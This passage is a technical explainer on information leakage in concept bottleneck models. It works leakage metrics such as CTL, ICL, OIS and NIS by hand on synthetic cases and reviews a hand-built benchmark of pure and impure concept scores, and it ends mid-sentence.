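# Synthetic benchmarks with known ground truth for testing leakage metrics

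## What leakage is and why its metrics need data with a known answer

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that makes its prediction in two steps. It first estimates a set of properties that people have names for, called concepts, such as "has a tail" or "the shape is a square". It then computes its final answer from those estimates alone, so that a person can read and correct the middle step. Leakage undermines this arrangement. It occurs when a unit that should report one concept also carries other information, which the second step uses. Researchers have proposed several leakage metrics since 2021, and much of the evidence for them comes from synthetic data, which a program generates by a known procedure.

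### The model and its variants

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write the model as f(g(x)). The function g maps the input x to the learned concepts ĉ, and the head f maps ĉ to the task label y.

For example, a model might sort photographs of animals, half of them frogs, a quarter cats and a quarter dogs, using the concepts "has fur" and "has a tail". The concept labels c, the true values that an annotator supplies, are (0, 0) for every frog and (1, 1) for every cat and dog. A head that works from the true concepts can identify all the frogs but has to guess between cat and dog, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%. The concept set is therefore incomplete. Adding "has retractable claws", which is true only of the cats, would complete it.

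Developers can train the two parts in three ways. In independent training, they fit g to the concept labels and, separately, fit the head to the true concepts. At test time the head receives predicted concepts instead of the true ones it was trained on, and *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) lists this mismatch among the method's drawbacks. In sequential training, they fit g first, freeze it, and fit the head to its outputs. In joint training, they fit both parts at once by minimising the task loss plus λ times the concept loss, so a larger λ penalises concept errors more heavily. Joint training approaches sequential training as λ grows without limit, and as λ approaches zero it produces an ordinary network trained only on the task.

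The training method affects accuracy. On Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues measured a task error of 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential training, 19.9% for joint training with λ = 0.01, and 17.5% for an ordinary network. The joint model may be more accurate than the other two CBMs because of slightly better concepts (3.1% concept error against 3.4%), leakage, or both, and the error rates don't show which.

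CBMs also differ in what g passes to the head. A hard CBM passes binary values, typically by rounding a probability at 0.5, and a soft CBM passes the probability itself. A logit CBM passes the unbounded score from which the network computes the probability; a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 4.6 to 0.99. Concept embedding models (CEMs), introduced in *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), pass a vector for each concept. The network computes two vectors per concept from the input, ĉ⁺ for "present" and ĉ⁻ for "absent", and a probability p̂. The head receives the mixture p̂ĉ⁺ + (1 − p̂)ĉ⁻. These richer representations tend to amplify leakage, according to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025).

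An intervention replaces a learned concept with a supplied value, usually the true one, before the head runs. If a soft CBM gives 0.1 for a tail that is clearly visible, the user changes 0.1 to 1. Logits have no natural values for "true" and "false", so Koh and colleagues use the 95th and 5th percentiles of the concept's logit over the training data. In a CEM, the user changes p̂ from 0.1 to 1, and the mixture 0.1ĉ⁺ + 0.9ĉ⁻ becomes ĉ⁺ alone. CEM training makes such replacements at random so that the head learns to respond to them. Because ĉ⁺ is itself computed from the photograph, a CEM can keep extra information through an intervention that would erase it from a soft CBM.

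### Entropy, mutual information and AUC

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable, in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy. The label y has 1.5 bits, because half the photographs show frogs, a quarter show cats and a quarter show dogs. Mutual information, I(a; b), is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of the other. The true values of fur and tail, c, identify the frogs but don't distinguish cats from dogs. Knowing c therefore leaves 0 bits of entropy for the frogs and 1 bit for the other half of the photographs. The average is 0.5 bits, so I(y; c) = 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit.

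The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores. For example, if two cats (the positive cases) score 0.9 and 0.6 and two dogs score 0.7 and 0.5, the cat scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Several leakage metrics train a probe, which is a small separate model, to predict some variable from the learned concepts, and report the probe's AUC.

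### How 0.97 can differ from 0.99

Suppose the animal classifier gives every cat 0.99 for fur and 0.97 for tail, and every dog 0.97 for fur and 0.99 for tail. All four values round to 1, so the concept accuracy is perfect. A head that subtracts the tail score from the fur score gets +0.02 for cats and −0.02 for dogs, and task accuracy rises from 75% to 100%. The learned concepts ĉ supply the half bit of information about y that the concept labels c lack, so I(y; ĉ | c) = 0.5 bits. The fur score alone separates cats from dogs with an AUC of 1, while the fur label, which is the same for both, gives 0.5.

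The pattern comes from Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022). *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* uses fur and tail as its example and explains why joint training rewards the pattern. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, an output of 0.97 instead of 0.99 for a concept that is present adds about 0.02 to the concept loss. If that difference lets the head identify cat or dog with certainty, where before it could only give each a probability of one half, the task loss falls by 0.69. The total loss therefore falls for any λ below about 34, and the bird model above used 0.01. On the logit scale the same two outputs are 3.5 and 4.6, a gap that even a simple head can use.

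The extra information here is about the task label, so this is concepts-task leakage. Interconcept leakage also occurs if the developers add the claws concept, because the fur score then reveals the value of that concept and the fur label does not.

Leakage can occur even when training does not reward it. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman et al., 2021) compared CBMs trained with a single concept each to an oracle that predicts the target from the true concept. The joint model had learned more about the target than the concept could supply, while independent and sequential models performed about as well as the oracle. This suggested that joint training caused the leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) then found leakage in a sequential model too. Its experiment removed all fours and fives from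 a set of handwritten digits and used "is a four" and "is a five" as the only concepts. The head should have done no better than chance at predicting whether a digit was odd or even, but it reached 69% accuracy.

The reason is geometric, as Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) illustrate in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*. A soft score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "concept present" and "concept absent". If dogs lie closer to the fur boundary than cats do, their fur scores will be lower, even though nobody trained g on species. Rounding removes that distance. A hard CBM that predicts every concept correctly has ĉ = c and so, by definition, no leakage. It can leak only through its mistakes, for instance by marking the tail absent on some dogs but never on cats. However, rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, such as doubt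 about whether a blurred or half-hidden tail is present.

In the example, leakage causes a correct intervention to produce a wrong label. The model has correctly predicted that a dog has fur, with a score of 0.97. A user looks at the dog, confirms that it has fur, and changes the score to 1. The tail score is still 0.99, so the fur score minus the tail score goes from −0.02 to +0.01, and the head switches its answer from dog to cat.

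### Why real data cannot validate a metric

A leakage metric assigns a number to a trained model. Checking that number requires knowing the correct one, which nobody knows for a model trained on real photographs. Because learned concepts are usually continuous and often high-dimensional, researchers can only estimate the relevant mutual information or use proxies, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) points out in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. Two metrics can agree on real data and still both be wrong, because their estimates may share a bias.

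Ordinary accuracy figures do not help detect leakage either. In *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) ran a small experiment with three independent concepts, training one CBM with probabilities and one with logits. The two models had nearly identical concept and task accuracy, but the correlations among their learned concepts were very different.

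Wrong labels also make leakage harder to measure, because leakage is defined as information beyond the concept label. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, reviewed the ten datasets that appear most often in 123 CBM papers. They mark six as having noisy concept annotations and five as having missing ones. For most of these datasets, it is also unclear which concepts matter to the task and whether the set is complete. CUB, the most popular, has every flaw on their list. Koh and colleagues cleaned its labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labeled as having black wings. If an unusual crow has a brown wing, a unit that correctly responds to it carries information that the label lacks, and a metric could count that information as leakage.

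### Three kinds of reference

Researchers have instead built situations in which they know at least part of the answer.

The most controlled option is planted leakage, where the experimenter writes the extra information into the learned concepts. The 0.99 and 0.97 above are an example, with no network involved and a leak of exactly half a bit. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) does this at larger scale, constructing the "estimated" concepts from a formula with an adjustable leakage term to keep control of the leak. Even so, an experimenter who knows what was leaked does not always know how much. The formula determines whether leakage should rise or fall when a setting changes, but does not give its value in bits, so a metric can pass the test by following the trend. Scores from a formula may also leak differently from scores learned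 in training.

Induced leakage comes from a model trained under conditions that provoke it, such as a missing concept, a small λ, or concepts irrelevant to the task. The digit experiment is an example. Its true concept labels were constant, so any accuracy above 50% had to come from extra information in the scores. The amount of extra information is unknown. By a standard inequality, 69% accuracy on a balanced yes-or-no question requires at least 0.11 bits, but the scores may contain much more that this head did not use.

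A behavioural proxy is the weakest of the three measures of the amount of leakage, although it is the closest to what users care about. One version, from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor from true concepts. This difference is 25 percentage points in the animal example. Another version is the accuracy a model loses under intervention. In knee x-ray grading, Koh and colleagues saw the error of a joint model with λ = 0.01 rise slightly when they gave it the true concepts.

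But interventions can be less effective for reasons unrelated to leakage. In the same x-ray study, replacing a three-layer head with a linear one made interventions less effective. In the independent and sequential models, this change does not affect g, so the learned concepts and any leakage in them stayed the same even though the proxy changed.

Loss under intervention can also miss leakage that is present. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the concept set is incomplete, some leakage is benign and even necessary (without it, the animal classifier stays at 75%), and that a leaky model can still respond well to interventions if its training also minimises the task loss with all concepts set to their true values. Such a model would leak but lose nothing under intervention. Whether or not one accepts the case for benign leakage, loss under intervention measures harm, and a metric meant to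 measure information needs a different check.

### Four requirements for a metric

With planted scores, an experimenter can test whether a metric meets its requirements. If every cat and every dog has the same pair of scores, say 0.98 and 0.98, nothing leaks and the metric should be zero. This is hard to achieve because the estimate has errors. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict y from c and another to predict it from c and ĉ together, then take the difference between the two estimated entropies. A few of their results were negative, which is impossible for the quantity they were estimating.

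A metric's reading should also rise with the amount leaked. If we swap the earlier 0.99 and 0.97 patterns on a random tenth of the cats and dogs, the scores point to the right animal nine times in ten, and the leak shrinks from 0.5 bits to about 0.27. Swapping them on a random half removes the leak. A metric that gave the same reading for 0.27 and 0.5 bits could detect leakage but would be unsuitable for ranking models.

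A leakage metric should not change when a model changes in a way that adds no information, such as doubling every logit. Correlated concepts are a more serious problem. Fur and tail always occur together in the animal photographs, so a unit that encodes only fur predicts the tail label with an AUC of 1 without any leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues show that the labels in CUB, a real dataset, are also highly correlated. They correct for this by subtracting a baseline that measures how well the true labels predict one another.

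The remaining requirement is repeatability. Many metrics train a probe or classifier from a random starting point on a finite sample, so measuring the same model twice can give different numbers. If two models' scores differ by less than this variation, the difference doesn't show which model leaks more.

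## Four small leaks worked by hand, and what each metric reads

Five metrics recur in tests on synthetic data: the conditional leakage measure, two scores that compare amounts of mutual information (CTL and ICL), and two that rely on probes (OIS and NIS). All five are supposed to measure leakage, yet the same model can score zero on one and half the maximum on another. The difference comes from their formulas, which can be worked out by hand for a model with two binary concepts.

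### The conditional leakage measure

Makonnen and colleagues measure the information that the learned concepts give about the task label to someone who already knows the true concepts:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H(y | c) is the entropy that remains in the task label when all the concept labels are known. H(y | ĉ, c) is the entropy that remains when the learned concepts are known as well. For the animal classifier, the difference between them is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits.

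The second term includes the labels c so that a model's mistakes don't count as negative leakage. Suppose y equals c1, and ĉ1 is wrong on a random 10% of inputs. The labels determine y, so H(y | c) = 0. Knowing only ĉ1 leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about y, so the formula would give −0.47 bits without c in the second term, whereas it gives 0 with c included.

The measure cannot exceed H(y | c). If the concept set is complete, H(y | c) is 0, so every model scores 0 whatever its learned concepts contain.

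Makonnen and colleagues estimate each entropy with one of their two classifiers. They average, over the test examples, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label (1 bit for a probability of 0.5, about 0.01 bits for 0.99). A poor classifier overstates the entropy, so errors in estimating H(y | c) raise the leakage estimate, while errors in estimating H(y | ĉ, c) lower it, sometimes below zero.

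### CTL and ICL

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, introduced the concepts-task leakage (CTL) and interconcept leakage (ICL) scores. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the CTL of concept i as

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

A unit for "has fur" should carry some information about the species, because fur itself does. The formula therefore subtracts the information in the concept label and counts only the excess. Espinosa Zarlenga uses the same comparison to define task leakage, which is present when I(ĉᵢ; y) is greater than I(cᵢ; y). Dividing by H(y) puts different tasks on one scale. One leaked bit gives a CTL of 1 if y has two equally common values, but only 0.13 if it has 200. The maximum replaces negative results with 0. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

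ICL applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)))

Here the subtraction accounts for concepts that really are correlated. Two variables can't share more information than the smaller of their entropies, and the smaller entropy is never above the square root of the product of the two, so the score stays between 0 and 1. A model's ICL is the average score over all pairs.

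The choice of normalisation can determine whether the metric detects a leak. Suppose every frog in the animal classifier gets the same pair of scores. The fur score then determines the tail score and vice versa, so the two scores share 1.5 bits, while the fur and tail labels share 1 bit. The formula above gives (1.5 − 1)/1.5 = 0.33. Dividing each mutual information by the entropies of its own pair instead gives 1.5/1.5 − 1/1 = 0, which misses the leak. The two versions agree if the concept labels are independent, because the subtracted term is then zero.

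The entropies in the denominator are also simplest to compute when a learned concept takes a limited number of values. Applying ICL to continuous scores requires choosing bins or another estimator. Bins of width 0.05 would put 0.97 and 0.99 together and hide the kind of leak in the animal example.

### OIS and NIS

The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) replaces mutual information with the accuracy of probes. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compute it in three steps for a model with k concepts:

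1. For every ordered pair of concepts i and j, train a probe to predict the label cⱼ from the learned concept ĉᵢ, and record its AUC on unseen data. These values form a k × k table called the purity matrix, π(ĉ, c).
2. Do the same with the label cᵢ in place of ĉᵢ. This gives the oracle matrix, π(c, c), which records how well the true concepts predict one another.
3. Subtract the oracle matrix from the purity matrix, square every entry of the difference, add the squares, take the square root, and multiply by 2/k.

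The formula is OIS = (2/k) ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

The idea came from an informal test by Mahinpei and colleagues, who asked whether a concept's score could predict the labels of other, independent concepts better than chance. The oracle matrix extends that test to correlated concepts by replacing chance with a new baseline, how well the true labels predict one another. The AUC is easier to compute than mutual information, stays within fixed bounds, and works for concepts that the model represents as vectors. No entry of the difference can be larger than 0.5, so the norm is at most k/2, and multiplying by 2/k puts the score between 0 and 1.

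The probes have to be non-linear. Suppose ĉ1 takes the values 0.01, 0.03, 0.97 and 0.99 equally often, and the corresponding values of c2 are 0, 1, 1 and 0. A linear probe can only keep the order of the scores or reverse it, so its AUC for c2 is 0.5 either way. A small network can single out the two middle values and reach an AUC of 1. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, which they train on 80% of the test data and score on the rest. When they varied the size of that layer on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, the OIS was nearly constant from 32 units upwards.

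OIS is computed on one learned concept at a time, so it can miss information that several units hold jointly. For example, one unit might carry a random bit w, and another might carry w XOR c2, which is 1 when exactly one of w and c2 is 1. Neither unit alone reveals anything about c2, but together they reveal it completely. The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) addresses this problem. For each concept j and threshold β, the "niche" of concept j is the set of learned concepts whose absolute correlation with the label cⱼ exceeds β. A classifier then predicts cⱼ from the learned concepts outside the niche. The NIS is the resulting AUC, averaged over all concepts and all values of β, which in practice run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

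The NIS is an AUC, so a model without leakage scores about 0.5 rather than 0, but it can score higher when concepts are correlated because the NIS doesn't subtract an oracle matrix. For example, two fair binary concepts that agree 75% of the time have a correlation of 0.5. If a model reports both perfectly, then for thresholds above 0.5, each concept falls outside the other's niche and can predict it with an AUC of 0.75. If the classifier uses that relationship, the NIS is about 0.63, although nothing has leaked. The OIS is 0, because the oracle matrix contains the same 0.75.

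The method of removing the niche from the classifier's input also matters. *concept based xai* (Kazhdan, 2022), a code library by one of the metric's co-authors, sets the learned concepts inside the niche to zero and then runs a classifier that has already been fitted. If that classifier learned to predict c2 from the unit for c2, it may not use a second copy of c2 in another unit. With the first unit set to zero, it can then do no better than chance, even though the copy is still there.

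### The four cases

The cases and scores below are original calculations from the definitions, not results from the papers. In each case, c1 and c2 are independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the second unit is perfect (ĉ2 = c2). Only the first unit and the task label change between cases. A unit that "encodes" two bits takes a different value for each of their four combinations, such as 0.01, 0.03, 0.97 and 0.99. The calculations assume ideal probes and unlimited data, so there is no estimation error.

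| Case | Task label y | What ĉ1 encodes | Conditional measure (bits) | Mean CTL | ICL | OIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | c1 XOR c2 | c1 and c2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| B | a hidden bit z | c1 and z | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | c1 XOR c2 | c1 and an unrelated bit w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | c1 XOR c2 | c1 with 10% random errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

In case A, the unit for c1 also gives away c2.

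- Conditional measure: c1 and c2 determine y, so H(y | c) = 0. Adding ĉ can't reduce that further, and 0 − 0 = 0.
- CTL: ĉ1 contains both bits and therefore determines y, so I(ĉ1; y) = 1 bit. The label c1 alone carries no information about y, because c2 is a fair coin that decides whether y equals c1 or its opposite. With H(y) = 1, CTL₁ = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The second unit is identical to its label, so CTL₂ = 0, and the mean is 0.5.
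- ICL: ĉ1 contains ĉ2, so they share 1 bit, while c1 and c2 share none. ĉ1 has four equally likely values and 2 bits of entropy, and ĉ2 has 1 bit. The score is (1 − 0)/√(2 × 1) = 0.71.
- OIS: ĉ1 predicts both labels with an AUC of 1. ĉ2 predicts c1 with an AUC of 0.5 and c2 with an AUC of 1. The purity matrix therefore has the rows (1, 1) and (0.5, 1). The true labels give (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Only one entry differs, by 0.5, so the norm is 0.5, and multiplying by 2/2 leaves 0.5.

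In Case B, the task label is decided by a hidden bit z that has no concept label, such as the missing "has retractable claws". The concept labels carry no information about y, so H(y | c) = 1 bit. The first unit reveals z, so H(y | ĉ, c) = 0 and the conditional measure is 1 bit. Since I(ĉ1; y) = 1 and I(c1; y) = 0, CTL₁ = 1. The second unit carries no information about z, so CTL₂ = 0 and the mean is again 0.5. The bits c1 and z are both independent of c2, so ĉ1 and ĉ2 share no information and ICL is 0. A probe on ĉ1 predicts c2 no better than chance, so the purity matrix equals the oracle matrix and OIS is 0.

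In case C, the first unit carries a full bit that is not in its label, such as the background colour in a dataset where colour is random. The concept labels determine y, so the conditional measure is 0. Knowing c1 and w without c2 gives no information about c1 XOR c2, so both CTL values are 0. The unit carries no information about c2, so ICL and OIS are 0 too.

H(ĉ1 | c1), the entropy left in the learned concept once its label is known, is 1 bit here, so a metric that computes it would detect w. But it would also be 1 bit if the unit had instead added a meaningless random bit to its output, so the metric could not distinguish encoding the background from adding harmless noise.

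Case D has no leak. The first unit gets c1 wrong one time in ten, at random. The labels still determine y, so the conditional measure is 0. On its own, c1 carries no information about c1 XOR c2, so a noisy copy of c1 carries none either, and CTL is 0. The errors are independent of c2, so ICL is 0. OIS uses the AUC of ĉ1 as a predictor of c1. Given one input with c1 = 1 and another with c1 = 0, ĉ1 is higher for the first with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two tie with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Counting ties as half, the AUC is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, compared with 1 for the oracle, a difference of −0.1. No other entry in the matrix differs from the oracle's, so the OIS is 0.1.

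The table omits NIS because in case A its value depends on the classifier. It is about 0.75 if the classifier uses the copy of c2 inside ĉ1, but about 0.5, the same as with no leakage, if the classifier relies on ĉ2 alone. In cases B and C, NIS is 0.5. In case D it rises to about 0.54 because the correlation between ĉ1 and c1 is only 0.8, so for thresholds above 0.8, ĉ1 falls outside the niche of c1. The classifier then predicts c1 from ĉ1, and NIS counts this as impurity even though ĉ1 is the unit meant to represent c1.

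### A benchmark tests a metric only against the leak it plants

A benchmark built like case A would make OIS and ICL look good and the conditional measure look broken, and one built like case B would do the opposite. Both results would be unfair because the metrics measure different things. The conditional measure tests whether the learned concepts help with the task beyond what all the concept labels provide together, while OIS tests whether one learned concept reveals the labels of the others. Planting information about c2 in the unit for c1 therefore tests OIS, but it doesn't show how well the conditional measure detects a hidden bit.

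CTL is 0.5 in both A and B. It can't distinguish a unit that has copied another concept from one that encodes something with no concept label, because it compares each learned concept only with its own label. In case A, ĉ1 contains information about y that is missing from c1 but not from c1 and c2 together. Whether this counts as "concepts-task leakage" is partly a matter of definition. The conditional measure is better for a developer who wants to know whether the concept set is missing something, since CTL would be positive even if the set were complete.

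ICL and OIS are both 0 in case B and positive in case A, but their scores can differ because ICL compares learned concepts with each other, while OIS compares them with labels. If we change case B so that both units encode the hidden bit z, they share 1 bit and each has 2 bits of entropy, so ICL rises from 0 to 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5. OIS remains 0 because neither unit contains information about the other's label. If we change case A so that ĉ2 is a coin flip, the two units share no information and ICL drops to 0, although ĉ1 still contains c2.

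These blind spots affect published comparisons. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds groups of CBMs that perform about equally well, using a penalty that pushes the models in each group to differ in their concept scores. One worry was that the models might differ by encoding extra information. The paper estimated CTL and ICL with a nearest-neighbour method and found that neither score rose with diversity. This is useful evidence against leaks like those in A and B, but it doesn't rule out case C, where models differ because their units encode information unrelated to the task or the other concepts.

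OIS and NIS also call for caution when concepts are missing. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty that limits the information passing into the concepts, and reports the lowest OIS and NIS of the methods compared, even after removing a large share of the concepts. Removing a concept makes it a hidden variable like z. If the purity matrix covers only the remaining concepts, a unit can encode a removed concept and leave OIS at 0, provided the removed concept is independent of the rest. To catch this leak, the evaluator has to keep the removed concepts' labels and add them to the matrix as extra columns.

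No score computed from the learned concepts alone can show whether the head uses them. Skirzyński and colleagues measured a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of 0.0000 for ECBM, an energy-based variant of the CBM. They attribute these values to ECBM predicting the label from the image and not from its concepts. Judged by the scores alone, ECBM would seem to leak the least of the models compared. Espinosa Zarlenga deals with such bypasses by treating the information that flows around the concepts as part of the concept representation, so that a leakage metric can measure it.

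The number of concepts also affects the scores. Adding eight perfectly learned, independent concepts to case A brings k to 10 and leaves the leak itself unchanged. Mean CTL falls from 0.5 to 0.1 because nine of the ten concepts score 0. OIS also falls to 0.1, because the factor 2/k shrinks. ICL drops from 0.71 to 0.016 because it is now an average over 45 pairs. In case B, the same addition leaves the conditional measure at 1 bit, since that measure doesn't average over concepts. An ICL of 0.016 might therefore mean negligible leakage everywhere or one unit that has copied another concept outright, and the individual entries are needed to tell which.

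### Why OIS counts missing information as impurity

Squaring the entries of the difference matrix removes their signs, so entries of +0.1 and −0.1 both add 0.01 to the sum. The positive entry means that a learned concept predicts a label better than it should, and the negative entry means that it predicts the label worse. This is deliberate, since Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the score as measuring undesired information that is "encoded, or lacking" in the learned concepts. OIS therefore measures missing information as well as leakage in the sense of extra information.

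The OIS can give the same score to a unit that contains no information about the concepts and a unit that contains an extra one. In an extreme version of case D, the first unit is a coin flip unrelated to the input. Its AUC for c1 falls from 1 to 0.5, the difference is −0.5, and the OIS is 0.5. The OIS is also 0.5 in case A, where the unit predicts its own concept perfectly and another one as well.

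This complicates any experiment in which a manipulation also makes the concepts harder to learn, because part or all of a rise in OIS may come from lower concept accuracy. The purity matrix already contains the information needed to separate the two effects. Negative entries on the diagonal show concepts that the model predicts poorly, and positive entries off the diagonal show concepts that it leaks. Summing only the positive differences would lower case D from 0.1 to 0 and leave case A at 0.5.

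### What clipping at zero does to CTL and ICL

CTL and ICL set negative differences to 0, a step called clipping, so that one unit's errors can't hide another unit's leak. Suppose y equals c1 and the first unit makes random errors 10% of the time. Then I(ĉ1; y) = 0.53 bits and I(c1; y) = 1 bit, a difference of −0.47. If the second unit has leaked 0.47 bits about y, the average without clipping is 0. With clipping, the first unit counts as 0 and the mean CTL is about 0.23.

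Clipping doesn't help when the errors and the leak are in the same unit. The difference inside CTL can be rewritten as

I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) = I(ĉᵢ; y | cᵢ) − I(cᵢ; y | ĉᵢ)

The first term on the right is the information about y that the unit has gained relative to its label, and the second is the information it has lost. CTL is positive only if the gain is larger. Let y have four values, one for each combination of c1 and a hidden bit z, and let ĉ1 encode c1 with 10% errors and z with 15% errors. The unit has gained 0.39 bits about z and lost 0.47 bits about c1. The difference is −0.08, so CTL₁ is 0. The conditional measure gives 0.39 bits because it does not subtract the loss. A concept that is hard to predict can therefore leak a fair amount and still have a CTL of 0.

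With real samples, clipping also gives a positive average score when there is no leakage. Suppose the true difference is 0 for three concepts, and an estimator returns +0.02, 0 and −0.02. The plain average is 0, which is correct. After clipping, the values are 0.02, 0 and 0, and the average is about 0.007. Averaging over more concepts doesn't fix this, because the negative errors that would have cancelled the positive ones are gone. If the errors follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation σ, the clipped average approaches about 0.4σ as concepts are added.

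That is large enough to matter for published values. A standard deviation of 0.03 would produce a score of 0.012 with no leakage, and Skirzyński and colleagues report an ICL of 0.0124 for an ordinary CBM, from a single training run. That value may well reflect real leakage, but it can't be interpreted without knowing the estimator's error. Makonnen and colleagues don't clip, and the negative estimates they report give readers some idea of how large the noise is. For a clipped score, an evaluator can get the same information by running the metric on learned concepts known not to leak, with the same sample size and number of concepts, and using the result as the zero point.

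## Hand-built pure and impure concept scores

When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed OIS and NIS in 2023, they first tested them on hand-built concept scores instead of a network's outputs. They wrote two sets of scores for the same labels, one without leakage and one in which every concept can be predicted from any single score. They argued that a metric that captures impurity should return "vastly different scores" for the two sets. OIS and NIS did distinguish the sets, while four older metrics gave nearly the same result for both. The test is weaker evidence of how well OIS and NIS measure a leak, because both came out far below the values that a perfect probe would give.

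### How the two sets are built

A program first generates the labels. For each of 3,000 samples, it draws five numbers from a joint normal distribution with mean zero and a covariance of 0.25 between every pair. Concept j is present if the j-th number is at least zero. The covariance imitates the mild correlations found among real concepts. If each number has a variance of 1, any two concepts are both present or both absent in about 58% of samples (1/2 + arcsin(0.25)/π).

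In the pure set, a concept that is present gets a random score between 0.95 and 1, and one that is absent gets a random score between 0 and 0.05, so the exact value within each range carries no information.

The impure set uses the same two ranges, but a score's position within its range encodes the other four concepts. Four binary labels have 16 combinations, so the program cuts each range into 16 equal sub-intervals about 0.003 wide. It reads the other four labels as a binary number from 0 to 15 and draws the score from the sub-interval with that number.

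Take a sample with the labels 1, 0, 1, 1, 0:

| Concept | Label | Other four labels | As a number | Range of pure score | Range of impure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0110 | 6 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.9688 to 0.9719 |
| 2 | 0 | 1110 | 14 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.0438 to 0.0469 |
| 3 | 1 | 1010 | 10 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.9813 to 0.9844 |
| 4 | 1 | 1010 | 10 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.9813 to 0.9844 |
| 5 | 0 | 1011 | 11 | 0 to 0.05 | 0.0344 to 0.0375 |

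Suppose the first impure score is 0.970. It is above 0.5, so concept 1 is present. It is also 0.020 above the bottom of its range, which puts it in sub-interval 6, so the other four labels are 0, 1, 1, 0. All five labels can therefore be read from this one score. Rounding the scores gives the correct labels in both the pure and impure sets, so both have 100% concept accuracy.

The size of the planted leakage is known here, which is rare. The five labels together have 4.85 bits of entropy (slightly less than 5, because they are correlated). Each impure score determines all five labels, and its own label accounts for 1 bit, so each impure score leaks 3.85 bits. The data has no task label, so the test covers only interconcept leakage.

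### What the six metrics returned

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared OIS and NIS with four metrics from disentanglement learning, a related field that aims to train models to represent each independent factor behind the data in its own unit. They generated the data with five random seeds and averaged the results.

- SAP (separated attribute predictability) takes each true concept, finds the two learned concepts that predict it best, for instance by linear regression, and reports the gap between them.
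- MIG (mutual information gap) reports the same kind of gap, measured in mutual information.
- R⁴ extends SAP with non-linear predictors and checks the prediction in both directions, from learned concept to true concept and back.
- DCI Disentanglement checks whether each learned concept matters for predicting only one true concept.

| Metric | Better if | Pure set (%) | Impure set (%) | p-value |
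|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIS | lower | 4.69 ± 0.43 | 22.58 ± 2.34 | 0.00007 |
| NIS | lower | 66.25 ± 2.31 | 72.36 ± 1.26 | 0.003 |
| SAP | higher | 48.74 ± 0.41 | 48.83 ± 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MIG | higher | 99.93 ± 0.03 | 99.93 ± 0.04 | 0.93 |
| R⁴ | higher | 99.95 ± 0.00 | 99.95 ± 0.00 | 0.98 |
| DCI Disentanglement | higher | 99.99 ± 0.00 | 99.50 ± 0.01 | 0.000000004 |

DCI has the smallest p-value, but its score fell by only half a percentage point. The p-value is tiny because the score hardly varies between seeds. Someone who saw only the 99.50% score would conclude that the concepts were almost perfectly separated.

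### Why the older metrics missed the leak

MIG fails because Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues estimated mutual information from a 20-bin histogram of the scores. Each bin between 0 and 1 is 0.05 wide, so the whole range for "absent" falls into the first bin and the whole range for "present" into the last. All 16 sub-intervals of a range therefore share a bin. After binning, pure and impure scores are both copies of the label, so no calculation on the binned values can separate them.

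Finer bins would have reversed the result. With 320 bins, each sub-interval gets its own bin, and the 3,000 samples average about 94 in each of the 32 bins in use. Every learned concept would then carry the full bit about every true concept, so the gap between the highest and second-highest mutual information would vanish and MIG would drop from nearly 100% to about 0. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that MIG failed because mutual information estimates are sensitive to such settings, and they take the result as support for using a probe's AUC instead. But they compared their probe with MIG at only one bin width, which could not have worked, so the result is weak evidence against mutual information itself.

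The other three metrics probably failed for reasons that finer bins would not fix. These explanations are inferences from the definitions:

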